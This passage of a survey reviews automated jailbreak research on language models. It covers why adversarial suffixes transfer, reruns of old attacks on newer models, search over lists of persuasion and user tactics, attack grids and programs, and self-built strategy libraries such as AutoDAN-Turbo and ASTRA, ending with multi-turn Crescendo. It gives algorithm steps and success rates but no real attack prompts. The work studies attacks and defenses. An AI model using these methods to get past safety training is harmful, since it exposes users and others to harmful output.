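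Overfitting can't explain why some suffixes do transfer. Ball and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in these numbers:

v = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

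push = (a · v, without the suffix) − (a · v, with the suffix)

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and a · v means multiplying a and v number by number and adding the products. If a · v is 12 for a plain request and 3 with a suffix attached, the push is 9.

Ball and colleagues then used a regression to predict which suffixes would work on which requests. The push was the best predictor on three of the four models. With the other features at their average, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, how strongly the plain request pointed toward refusal mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was made for explained at most about 5% of the variation.

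This is evidence that successful suffixes have a common effect inside a model. It is weaker evidence that different models share the weakness, because the push depends on the target's own activations. It also doesn't explain why a suffix that GCG found on one model should push another model the same way. The regression found a similar pattern for suffixes that transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to analyze.

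Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2, which raised the share of successful combinations only modestly, from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. At the highest settings, the share fell below 1.4%. The researchers also reworded requests to point more or less toward refusal. Rewordings that pointed more toward refusal tended to be harder to break, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18.

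Suffixes may also transfer because they mean something. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of GCG's strings contained readable fragments, one of which in effect told the model how to begin its reply. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that a model may treat an apparently meaningless string as harmful text. When the researchers mapped the strings by meaning, they lay close to the text they had been optimized to produce. If this is right, the suffixes that transfer best are partly ordinary instructions written in an unusual form, and token-level and strategy-level attacks are less distinct than they seem. This remains a hypothesis, and some of Zou and colleagues' strings had no readable parts.

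A more specific explanation is shared training data. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in a sense an imitation of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image models transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues thought this might be why their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 and badly on Claude 2. The later results with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o fit this explanation.

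They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether transfer to the originals improves. They found that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies had the highest average success on closed models, but an average over several closed models can't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

Meade and colleagues made an imitation of Llama 2 7B by training its base model on Llama 2's replies. The imitation refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks. GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps but took much longer to break the original. An imitation can learn to refuse without becoming any harder to attack, so training one model on another's replies doesn't guarantee that they share the same weaknesses.

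Safety methods might be the common factor instead. Preference optimization may help, since the open models trained with it were much harder to break. But it may not be enough, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 with human preferences, and suffixes from Vicuna worked on that model.

Tactics most likely work across models because many developers collected similar examples of harmful requests and so left the same gap in their safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons why harmful requests phrased in the past tense succeed. The training examples may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events than about the past, or models may have learned that questions about history are mostly innocent.

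Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo also removed its weakness to past-tense requests. The training data mixed ordinary conversations with 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When the rewordings made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate on 50 other requests fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With 2% rewordings, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. A few hundred examples were enough to remove the weakness, which suggests that the model was capable of refusing past-tense requests but had never learned to.

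Bisconti and colleagues suspect that a model also has to be capable enough to understand a poem's request. Attacks in verse succeeded 6.1% of the time against GPT-5, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 1.5% against GPT-5 nano. But the pattern reversed for OpenAI's open models, with 23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger, and Google's three models hardly differed. Vulnerability varied much more by developer than by model size.

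### Old attacks on newer models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 published attacks under one protocol, using AI agents to turn each attack's paper into a working program. One agent extracted a plan from the paper, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent it back if anything was missing. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code.

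To check the results, Fang and colleagues ran each program in the setting its paper had used, mostly against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points, but some were higher and others lower, so the mean difference was only +0.26 points. That mean makes the reproductions look slightly more accurate than they were. The system made a second attempt only when a program fell more than ten points short of its paper, and it never corrected a program that exceeded its paper's rate.

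They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The programs searched again on each target, so each attack could adapt to the model as far as its design allowed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, every attack succeeded at least half of the time, and the average success rate was 78.8%. The average was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

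Several well-known attacks had stopped working. Fang and colleagues had reproduced TAP at 86% on GPT-4o, but it scored 0% on GPT-5.1. DeepInception, a 2023 attack that puts the request inside a story, also scored 0%, down from 42% on GPT-4. Fifteen of the 30 attacks scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B.

An attack's age was a poor predictor of whether it still worked. On GPT-5.1, AIM (June 2025) scored 0%, AIR (October 2024) scored 78%, and the two variants of JAIL-CON (October 2025) scored 90% and 94%. GPT-OSS-120B resisted nearly every attack, but Mousetrap, which came out months before the model, succeeded on 82% of requests. Testing GPT-OSS-120B with only a handful of famous attacks would have made it seem almost unbreakable. Results also varied between models, with one variant of JAIL-CON scoring 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B.

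The suite has no white-box attacks, so it omits GCG. The best evidence that suffix attacks have aged is still the drop in their success from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4o in 2024, but the studies behind it used different suffixes, requests and judges. Fang and colleagues' newest target, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, so their results don't cover models released since.

Fang and colleagues' comparison between types of search is less solid than their results for single attacks. Across all ten targets, attacks that use the target's replies to improve the prompt had the highest average success rate, at 60.3%. On GPT-5.1, however, they averaged 26.8%, against 50.9% for attacks that draw many candidates at random. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when a model's refusals reveal little. But the random group has only five attacks, and two are variants of JAIL-CON. Without those two, the group's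 average on GPT-5.1 would be about 23%, slightly below that of the feedback attacks, so its lead on this model came from JAIL-CON's way of disguising the request.

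## 2024 to 2026: supplying the search with a list of human tactics

PAIR's attacker model started from three human-written approaches in its instructions, and nearly all of its successes on Vicuna came from one of them. From 2024 on, several groups of researchers instead compiled long lists of tactics that people use. For each attack, a program picks one or more tactics from the list, and a language model rewrites the request to match. The model no longer has to come up with the tactic, so its tendency to repeat itself matters less.

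To get the rye bread recipe, the program might pick "expert endorsement", and the model would write a prompt in which professional bakers recommend rye to beginners. If that failed, the program might pick "time pressure", and the model would write one that mentions guests arriving in a few hours. The two prompts share few words, but the program gets from one to the other by choosing a different tactic from the list.

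### Persuasion techniques from social science

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. Most of the techniques are ordinary, such as logical appeal, storytelling and asking for a favor, but the paper classes nine as unethical, including threats and false promises.

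Language models often refuse to rewrite harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it. Their 120 training examples, three per technique, all concerned the same harmful request, but the model learned to apply the techniques to other requests. The researchers found that about 93% of its prompts used the intended technique. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) skips the training and uses an uncensored model to write one version of each request per persuasive principle.

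Zeng and colleagues first tried every technique on GPT-3.5. They used 42 requests from 14 risk categories and wrote 20 prompts for each pairing of request and technique, or 33,600 in all. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats had little effect. But the best technique depended on the risk category. Logical appeals did well on unauthorized legal advice and worse on political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals did the reverse. Each category had only three requests, so some of these differences may come from the requests themselves.

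For the main test, the program tried the 40 techniques in turn for up to ten rounds per request, stopping when one succeeded. A success required the judge's top harmfulness score. The table shows attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests after three rounds, or up to 120 prompts.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
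| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

After ten rounds, persuasion reached 92% to 94% on Llama 2 and the two GPT models.

PAIR had about the same number of prompts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list because Zeng and colleagues had retrained their rewriting model for this test on 230 prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5. PAIR had no such preparation. GCG also did far worse on Llama 2 than in Zou and colleagues' own test, probably in part because the judge was stricter.

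Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. After three rounds, however, the two models differed by only one request out of 50.

Defenses designed for gibberish suffixes did little against these prompts. The random character changes that SmoothLLM uses lowered the ten-round success rate by 6 to 18 percentage points on the GPT models and not at all on Llama 2. Paraphrasing the prompt helped more, but persuasion still succeeded on 60% of requests to GPT-4.

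### Rainbow Teaming: a grid of subjects and styles

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) wanted a varied collection of attacks rather than one attack per request. Their program keeps a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. They adapted the risk categories from Llama Guard's, chose the styles themselves, and wrote examples by hand to show a language model how to convert a prompt to each style.

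The program starts by filling the grid with prompts that a language model writes from scratch. It then repeats the following steps 2,000 times. The cells named in these steps come from the paper's illustration.

1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random, for example one about criminal planning that uses role-play.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, for example fraud with misspellings. Cells whose current prompts work poorly are more likely to come up.
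3. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, changing the subject to fraud and then the style to misspellings.
4. If the new wording is still too close to the original, the program discards it.
5. The target model replies to the new prompt.
6. A judge model compares this reply with the one that the destination cell's current prompt produced, and decides which is more harmful. It judges the pair several times, with the replies in both orders, and the majority wins.
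7. The prompt with the more harmful reply takes the cell. The original role-play prompt stays where it was.

Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores because language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two replies than when they grade one. Scores also can't rank a new prompt above one that already has the maximum.

At the end, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program makes up its own requests and can end up with ones that the target answers readily, so these figures aren't the usual attack success rates. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave it 100 fixed requests from JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but only 7 according to the benchmark's own judge. PAIR, with the same attacker model and twice as many prompts, succeeded on 11 and 1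 respectively.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the program, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. Both did worse on Llama 2 7B than the full program. The single-cell version used the same list and models as the full program, so its lower success rate is good evidence that a prompt that works in one category is a useful starting point for another.

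The grid alone does not guarantee varied prompts. The program chooses the cell before the model writes the prompt and never checks the style afterward, so a prompt in the misspellings column might not contain any misspellings. Removing the wording filter in step 4 raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike, because the program reused the most effective ones in many cells. The grid also holds only one prompt per cell, while *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that is good enough.

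Fine-tuning on the collected prompts made the model safer but didn't fully protect it against new prompts in the same styles. After training on 1,200 of the prompts paired with refusals, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 0.3% of 300 other prompts from the same program, down from 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model with the same ten styles, and the prompts that filled the grid worked 39% of the time.

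### WildTeaming: tactics from chat logs

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) drew their list from what chatbot users had written. From two public collections of conversations, they kept the single-turn ones in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They then sent the prompts to Tulu 2 7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew harmful replies. They read about 200 of these and identified and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then matched the remaining prompts to known tactics and named new ones.

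GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of human tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by similarity. The list includes familiar tactics, such as personas, and others that nobody had systematically documented, such as opening with a disclaimer or disguising harm as humor.

The size of the list depends heavily on how finely GPT-4 divides prompts. It counted an average of 6.3 tactics in each user prompt, 4.6 in each PAIR prompt and 3.9 in each of Zeng and colleagues' prompts, each of which was meant to apply only one persuasion technique. GPT-4 evidently counts smaller features than Zeng and colleagues do. The total also grows with the number of prompts, so the 5,688 clusters from almost 17,000 user prompts are hard to compare with the 162 from 400 PAIR prompts.

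To write an attack, the program picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them all to the request. Two filters discard prompts that have drifted off topic or become harmless. The program doesn't use the target's replies to decide what to try next.

On 159 HarmBench requests, WildTeaming did about as well as PAIR, with success rates of 80% for WildTeaming and 79% for PAIR on GPT-4, and 93% and 94% on Vicuna. WildTeaming was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. On a measure that averages the success rates for finding one to five distinct attacks in 30 tries, it scored 88% on Vicuna, compared with 60% for PAIR. On GPT-4, the scores were 60% and 45%. PAIR's attacker model could have written any of these prompts, so the main benefit of the list of tactics was more varied prompts.

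Jiang and colleagues also used the method to build WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 training examples. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions and another on the same instructions plus 200,000 of these examples. Adding the examples cut the success rate of new WildTeaming attacks, which draw on the same list of tactics, from 71% to 1.7%. The protection was weaker but still substantial against a separate collection of human-written "Do Anything Now" prompts, whose success rate fell from 66% to 14%.

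### h4rm3l: attacks as small programs

The tactics in these lists are descriptions that a language model interprets. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, wrote them as code instead. Their language, embedded in Python, has a set of basic operations that each take a text and return another. One might translate the text, another might encode it, and others might rewrite it persuasively or add a persona. An attack is a chain of operations, and it can be applied to any request:

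attack(request) = operation₃(operation₂(operation₁(request)))

The researchers coded the operations from published attacks, including persuasion, from Zeng and colleagues. They also included two general operations, one that adds any text before or after the request and one that runs any Python function on it. These two let the language express every way of turning one text into another.

The search starts from 22 known attacks. In each round, a language model sees 15 example programs and writes up to 20 new ones. The search tests each new program on five AdvBench requests and adds those that score above average to the pool of examples. Choosing the next 15 examples is a bandit problem, because the search must balance programs that have worked against programs it has hardly tried. GPTFuzzer had the same problem when choosing templates.

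One of Doumbouya and colleagues' solutions draws a random number for each example from a beta distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1:

priority ~ Beta(λts, λt(1 − s))

Here s is the example's success rate, t is the round number, and λ is a constant. The draws have mean s and standard deviation √(s(1 − s)/(λt + 1)). With λ = 1 and s = 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.35 in the first round and 0.07 in the fiftieth. A weak example can therefore easily get a high draw and another chance early on, but in later rounds the strongest examples are nearly always chosen. Choosing examples this way did better than choosing them at random.

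The search produced 15,891 new attacks on six models. Doumbouya and colleagues count 2,656 as successful because they worked on at least two of five requests, an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Many of these could be luck, since an attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass this test about 8% of the time. Their judge was also only 78% accurate on 122 replies that people had labeled. The researchers then ran the ten best attacks for each model on all six. Several succeeded more than 90% of the time, including on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but an attack that was highly effective on one model rarely did as well on the others.

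Doumbouya and colleagues also removed all the specific operations and left only the two general ones. The search could in principle still reach every attack, but its success rate fell substantially. The list therefore helped mainly by making good attacks easier to find, which matters because a search has only a limited number of tries.

### Adaptive Instruction Composition: learning which entries work

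WildTeaming draws from its list at random and learns nothing from its successes. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, added a small neural network that learns which combinations work on a particular target. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's data, and put the number of combinations of one request with two tactics at over 8 trillion. The exact product is

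50,500 × 13,311 × 13,311 ≈ 8.95 trillion

This total counts each pair of tactics in both orders and includes pairs of a tactic with itself. Without those repeats there are 50,500 × (13,311 × 13,310 / 2), or about 4.47 trillion, combinations. The difference hardly matters, since no program could try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations in either case. The main experiments used only one tactic per request, which gives 672 million combinations, and a further test used three.

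Each trial goes as follows. The program draws 500 combinations at random. It has already computed an embedding of each request and each tactic and compressed it to ten numbers. From these, the network predicts the chance of success, μ, and the program computes how uncertain that prediction is, σ. It draws a random score for each combination:

score ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The program picks the combination with the highest score. Mixtral, the attacker model, uses it to write a prompt, the target replies, and Llama Guard 2 decides whether the reply is harmful. The network then learns from the result. Because similar texts have similar embeddings, a success also raises the predictions for related, untried combinations. The program never repeats a combination that has succeeded.

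Because the score is random, combinations with uncertain predictions sometimes get tried even when their predicted success rate is lower. Suppose one combination has a predicted success rate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has a predicted rate of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The second will get the higher score about one time in four. If it is tried and fails, the uncertainty for it and similar combinations shrinks.

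A constant λ controls how fast that happens. In the simplest case, a network with a single weight, the uncertainty after n similar trials is

σ² = λ / (λ + n)

After ten trials, σ is 0.30 if λ is 1, but only 0.03 if λ is 0.01. Zymet and colleagues used λ = 1 for a cautious version that keeps exploring and λ = 0.1 or 0.01 for an aggressive version that soon concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the share of 10,000 trials that succeeded.

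| Target model | Random combination | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The aggressive version was 2.2 to 5.1 times as successful as random combination, and the cautious version was 1.4 to 1.8 times as successful. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that success more than doubled, which is true only of the aggressive version.

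Some of the gain probably comes from the choice of harmful request, which the network makes along with the choice of tactics. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version's 4,500 successes used 2,933 different tactics but only 1,052 different requests, concentrated on medical and health topics. Zymet and colleagues conclude that the targets resist certain subjects more than certain tactics. If so, the network may have learned mostly which subjects are easy. That could also explain why it still beat random combination when they trained it on one model and used it on another without retraining, since the same subjects may be easy on both models.

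A test on 400 HarmBench requests avoids this problem because the requests were fixed and the network could choose only the tactic. The network had up to 150 tries per request. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, five best techniques | 27% | 16% |
| PAIR | 53% | 22% |
| TAP | 63% | 24% |
| GCG, suffixes from other models | 65% | 24% |
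| Rainbow Teaming | – | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 67% |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 100% | 93% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects its own strategies, is the closest competitor and had a similar budget. The other rows are harder to compare. The persuasion attack probably got only five prompts per request, the number *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used when following the same design. Even an attack with a 2% chance of success per try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 tries. Zymet and colleagues don't report how random combination does with 150 tries, so the test can't show how much the learning added.

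### How the list limits the search

Every list leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on who made it and from what.

| Design | Source of the tactics | What the search can't easily find |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Social science | Tactics that don't persuade, such as encodings |
| Rainbow Teaming | Ten styles chosen by the researchers | Any other style |
| WildTeaming, Adaptive Instruction Composition | Single-turn prompts by chatbot users | Tactics that take several messages |
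| h4rm3l | Published attacks | Attacks that depend on the target's earlier replies |

None of Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds, whereas encodings had worked on Claude v1.3 for some of Wei and colleagues' requests. Forty techniques of the same general kind may cover a narrower range of attacks than four very different ones.

The way Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts also biased the list. They kept only prompts that worked on Tulu 2 7B, so they would have lost any tactic that a small model can't follow, probably including encoded requests. They may also have lost subtle tactics, because they dropped a prompt if the moderation tool flagged neither it nor the reply. And since they kept only single-turn conversations, the list has no tactics that split a task over several messages.

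A long list of tactics can still be repetitive. Zymet and colleagues grouped the tactics behind the cautious version's successes on Llama 3 70B and found only nine families. Fictional framing, role-play, obfuscation and false justifications made up about 89% of the total. People have used most of these tactics since the first ChatGPT jailbreaks. Their share may be large because they work best, or because users write them most often and the list contains many versions of them.

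Combining tactics gets around some of these limits. It worked well for Wei and colleagues, and both h4rm3l and WildTeaming can produce combinations that nobody has tried. But these combinations still consist of old tactics, which developers can collect and train against. The newest model attacked in any of these experiments, Llama 3.3, dates from late 2024, so it isn't clear how well the lists of tactics work on current models.

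Alternatively, the attacker model can extend the list itself. Zymet and colleagues value AutoDAN-Turbo because it can learn tactics that may be new to researchers, but they note that it discovered only a few dozen over many trials.

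## 2024 to 2026: attackers that collect their own strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo starts with an empty list of tactics and adds to it as it attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed it this way because a list written in advance contains only the tactics its writers thought of. The program compares its better prompts with its worse ones, has a language model describe the difference, and saves the description for later requests.

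They call each saved description a strategy, which they define as any text that raises an attack's score when the attacker adds it. A strategy can be a recognizable tactic, such as a persona, or a lucky change of wording that a language model has named.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

Besides the target, the program uses an attacker model that writes prompts, a scorer that rates the replies, and a summarizer that compares attempts. In the main tests, one model served as both attacker and summarizer. The library grows as follows:

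1. The attacker model receives a harmful request and writes a prompt, using any approach it can think of.
2. The target replies, and the scorer rates the reply.
3. The program repeats these steps up to 150 times, or until a reply scores above 8.5.
4. It picks two of the attempts at random. If one scored higher, the summarizer compares them and writes a name and a short definition for the improvement.
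5. The program saves this strategy, with the better prompt as an example, unless the library already contains it.

The program stores each strategy under an embedding of the target's reply to the lower-scoring prompt, so it can apply what it learned from one request to another. Suppose the target refuses to give the rye bread recipe because hot ovens are dangerous. The program searches for similar earlier replies and finds one after which adding a baker's endorsement raised the score from 2 to 8. It then gives the attacker model that strategy and its example, and the model must use the strategy.

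The instructions depend on how much the stored strategies helped before. If a strategy gained more than 5 points, the attacker model receives only that strategy, as in the example. If the gains were between 2 and 5, it receives several strategies and may combine them. If the best gain was below 2, the program lists those strategies as ones to avoid and asks for something else. PAIR and TAP also use the target's replies, but they start from nothing with each new request.

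Liu, Li and colleagues built an initial strategy library using 50 requests, then made five passes through HarmBench's 400 text requests while the library kept growing. For the test, they froze the library and attacked the same 400 requests again.

### What the library adds

The table shows attack success rates as judged by HarmBench's classifier. AutoDAN-Turbo used Gemma 7B as its attacker model. The other attacks' figures appear to be HarmBench's own. The GCG suffixes used against GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 came from open models.

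| Target model | Plain request | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 42.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 67.0% | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 60.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.3% | 22.3% | 36.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

AutoDAN-Turbo did much better than TAP on every model here except Claude 2.1, where it did no better than sending the plain request. On the Llama 2 models, its library of strategies beat GCG's twenty-token suffix by only four or five points, though GCG needs the target's gradients and AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't.

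The success rates are also a poor measure of how useful the replies were. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged 57.7% across eight targets, but its StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.25. Even if every failed attack scored zero, the successes would average only about 0.43. Rainbow Teaming, the next best attack, averaged 33.1% and 0.13, which gives about 0.39 by the same calculation. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead therefore came mostly from succeeding more often.

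Liu, Li and colleagues also measured how the success rate grew with the number of queries while the program was building its library. These are the results on Llama 3 70B:

| Queries per request | GCG, suffixes from other models | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| 20 | 23.8% | 21.5% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| 25 | 23.8% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| 75 | 23.8% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 52.7% |
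| 125 | 23.8% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 63.8% |

At ten queries per request, the four attacks performed about equally. The other three attacks stopped improving by 25 queries, while AutoDAN-Turbo continued to improve. The plateau may be partly due to Liu, Li and colleagues running their models at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from their output. If that included PAIR's attacker model, many of its streams would have repeated one another because they start from the same instructions.

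Once the library was complete, a successful attack took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. That average excludes the queries used to build the library. The test also favored the program, since the library contained example prompts from earlier attacks on the same 400 requests. On requests from other public datasets, the success rate fell by less than four points, so the strategies also worked on other requests, at least those of that kind.

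### Adding strategies from published attacks

AutoDAN-Turbo can also use strategies that people devised. Liu, Li and colleagues took seven from academic papers, including ciphers, ASCII art and prompts that mix languages. They added these to the library either at the start, when it was empty, or after the program had run 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy.

| Target model | Attacker model | No human strategies | Added at the start | Added after the search stalled |
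|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma 7B | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

The human strategies helped slightly in every row, but the gain in the third row is doubtful. The main results give 83.8% for the same attacker and target without human strategies. If that figure is right, adding them didn't help there.

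Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, relied much more on published attacks. Their program, JailExpert, starts with the results of four of them, including GPTFuzzer and Wei and colleagues' methods. Each record contains the original request, the full prompt, the template, the changes to the request's wording, and how often the combination has worked and failed. The program groups the records by how the attack shifted the request's meaning:

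shift = embedding of the full prompt − embedding of the plain request

For a new request, the attack applies the most successful template from each group and checks which results show a shift typical of their group. It tries those first and updates the counts as it goes.

JailExpert succeeded on an average of 90% of 110 requests across seven models, and AutoDAN-Turbo on 73%. The difference was largest on Llama 2 7B, at 97% against 58%, and the two tied at 76% on GPT-4. JailExpert had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had collected its records by attacking the same models with other requests. The comparison still suggests that a program does better with a good collection of published attacks than with strategies it works out itself.

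### Splitting, training and learning from failure

Later programs changed what the search stores and what it does with failures. One approach breaks strategies into parts. *Obscure but Effective* (2026), which writes its attacks in Classical Chinese, describes a strategy by eight choices, among them the role the model should play, the setting, the style and the metaphor. The set of all strategies is then

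S = D₁ × D₂ × … × D₈

where each D is the list of options for one choice. If every list had five options, 40 options in total would give 5⁸, or 390,625, strategies. The search can also change one part, such as the setting, and keep the rest, which is a smaller step than changing the whole tactic.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar split in *Breaking the Ceiling*, based on a psychological theory of persuasion, and used a genetic algorithm to recombine the parts. They reported success rates above 90% on Claude 3.5, where the earlier methods they tested had failed completely. This is good evidence that combinations can succeed where single strategies fail, as Wei and colleagues had found with a much smaller set.

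*DARWIN* (2026) recombines whole strategies. It starts with 50 from public sources, such as technical documents, online discussions and safety reports, and expands the pool to 200 by collecting more and by combining and altering existing ones. A candidate joins the pool only if it works often enough on Qwen 2.5 7B. This filters out useless strategies, but probably also those that need a more capable target to understand them, the same problem as WildTeaming's test on Tulu 2 7B.

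*Auto-RT* (2025) trains an attacker model to write strategies using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The attacker's experience is stored in those weights instead of in a library, so its strategies are harder to inspect than AutoDAN-Turbo's. A well-trained target refuses nearly everything at first, which leaves the attacker no rewards to learn from. Auto-RT therefore also trains it on weakened versions of the target that comply more readily, and abandons unpromising strategies early. The paper reports that the method was more effective and more varied than earlier ones in tests on 16 white-box models and two black-box models with 70 billion parameters each.

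Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, took up the other gap and saved failures as well as successes. In their program, ASTRA, GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 10, and another model extracts a lesson from every attempt:

- A score of 10 produces a strategy with directions for using it.
- A score between 5 and 10 produces a strategy with suggestions for improving it.
- A score of 5 or less produces a warning about what to avoid.

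ASTRA sorts the lessons into three libraries. For each new request, it finds the most similar earlier requests and gives the attacker model three lessons from each library. This lets ASTRA use its libraries from the first prompt, while AutoDAN-Turbo needs one failed attempt first because it looks up similar replies.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested ASTRA on the 400 HarmBench requests with up to ten queries each, using GLM-4.5 as the attacker model and counting only a score of 10 as a success. ASTRA's success rate averaged 80.6% over eight models, and it needed 2.4 queries per success. The highest rate among the other attacks they tested was 60.0%. ASTRA reached 93.8% on GPT-4o and 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Llama 3 8B it succeeded on 54.5% of requests, fewer than the 68.0% for ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them in handwritten scenarios. The comparison didn't include AutoDAN-Turbo.

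They then removed one part of ASTRA at a time and averaged the results on five of the models.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 71.9% |
| Without the library of failures | 65.4% |
| Without the library of near-misses | 65.3% |
| With a plain success or failure instead of a score | 62.1% |
| With raw records instead of extracted lessons | 61.7% |
| Without the library of successes | 58.6% |
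| Without retrieval | 48.5% |

Learning from failures added about six points, half as much as learning from successes. The version without retrieval presumably had GLM-4.5 devise attacks without stored strategies, and it still succeeded on almost half of the requests. PAIR averaged about 23% on the same five models with the same budget. The libraries therefore can't explain all of ASTRA's lead over PAIR, and much of the rest is probably due to the attacker model or its instructions.

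The ten-query budget also excludes queries made for earlier requests. The libraries start empty and fill up over the 400 requests, so later attacks benefit from up to 4,000 earlier queries, while each PAIR search has only its own ten.

### Attacks over several turns

All of these programs search for a single prompt. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented Crescendo, which spreads an attack over a conversation. It opens with harmless questions and moves toward the goal in small steps, often by building on what the target has just written. For rye bread, it might ask about the history of baking, then about a bakery mentioned in the reply, and then for a description of the baker's morning. Crescendo began as a manual method, which the researchers then automated with a model that writes each message based on the target's last reply.

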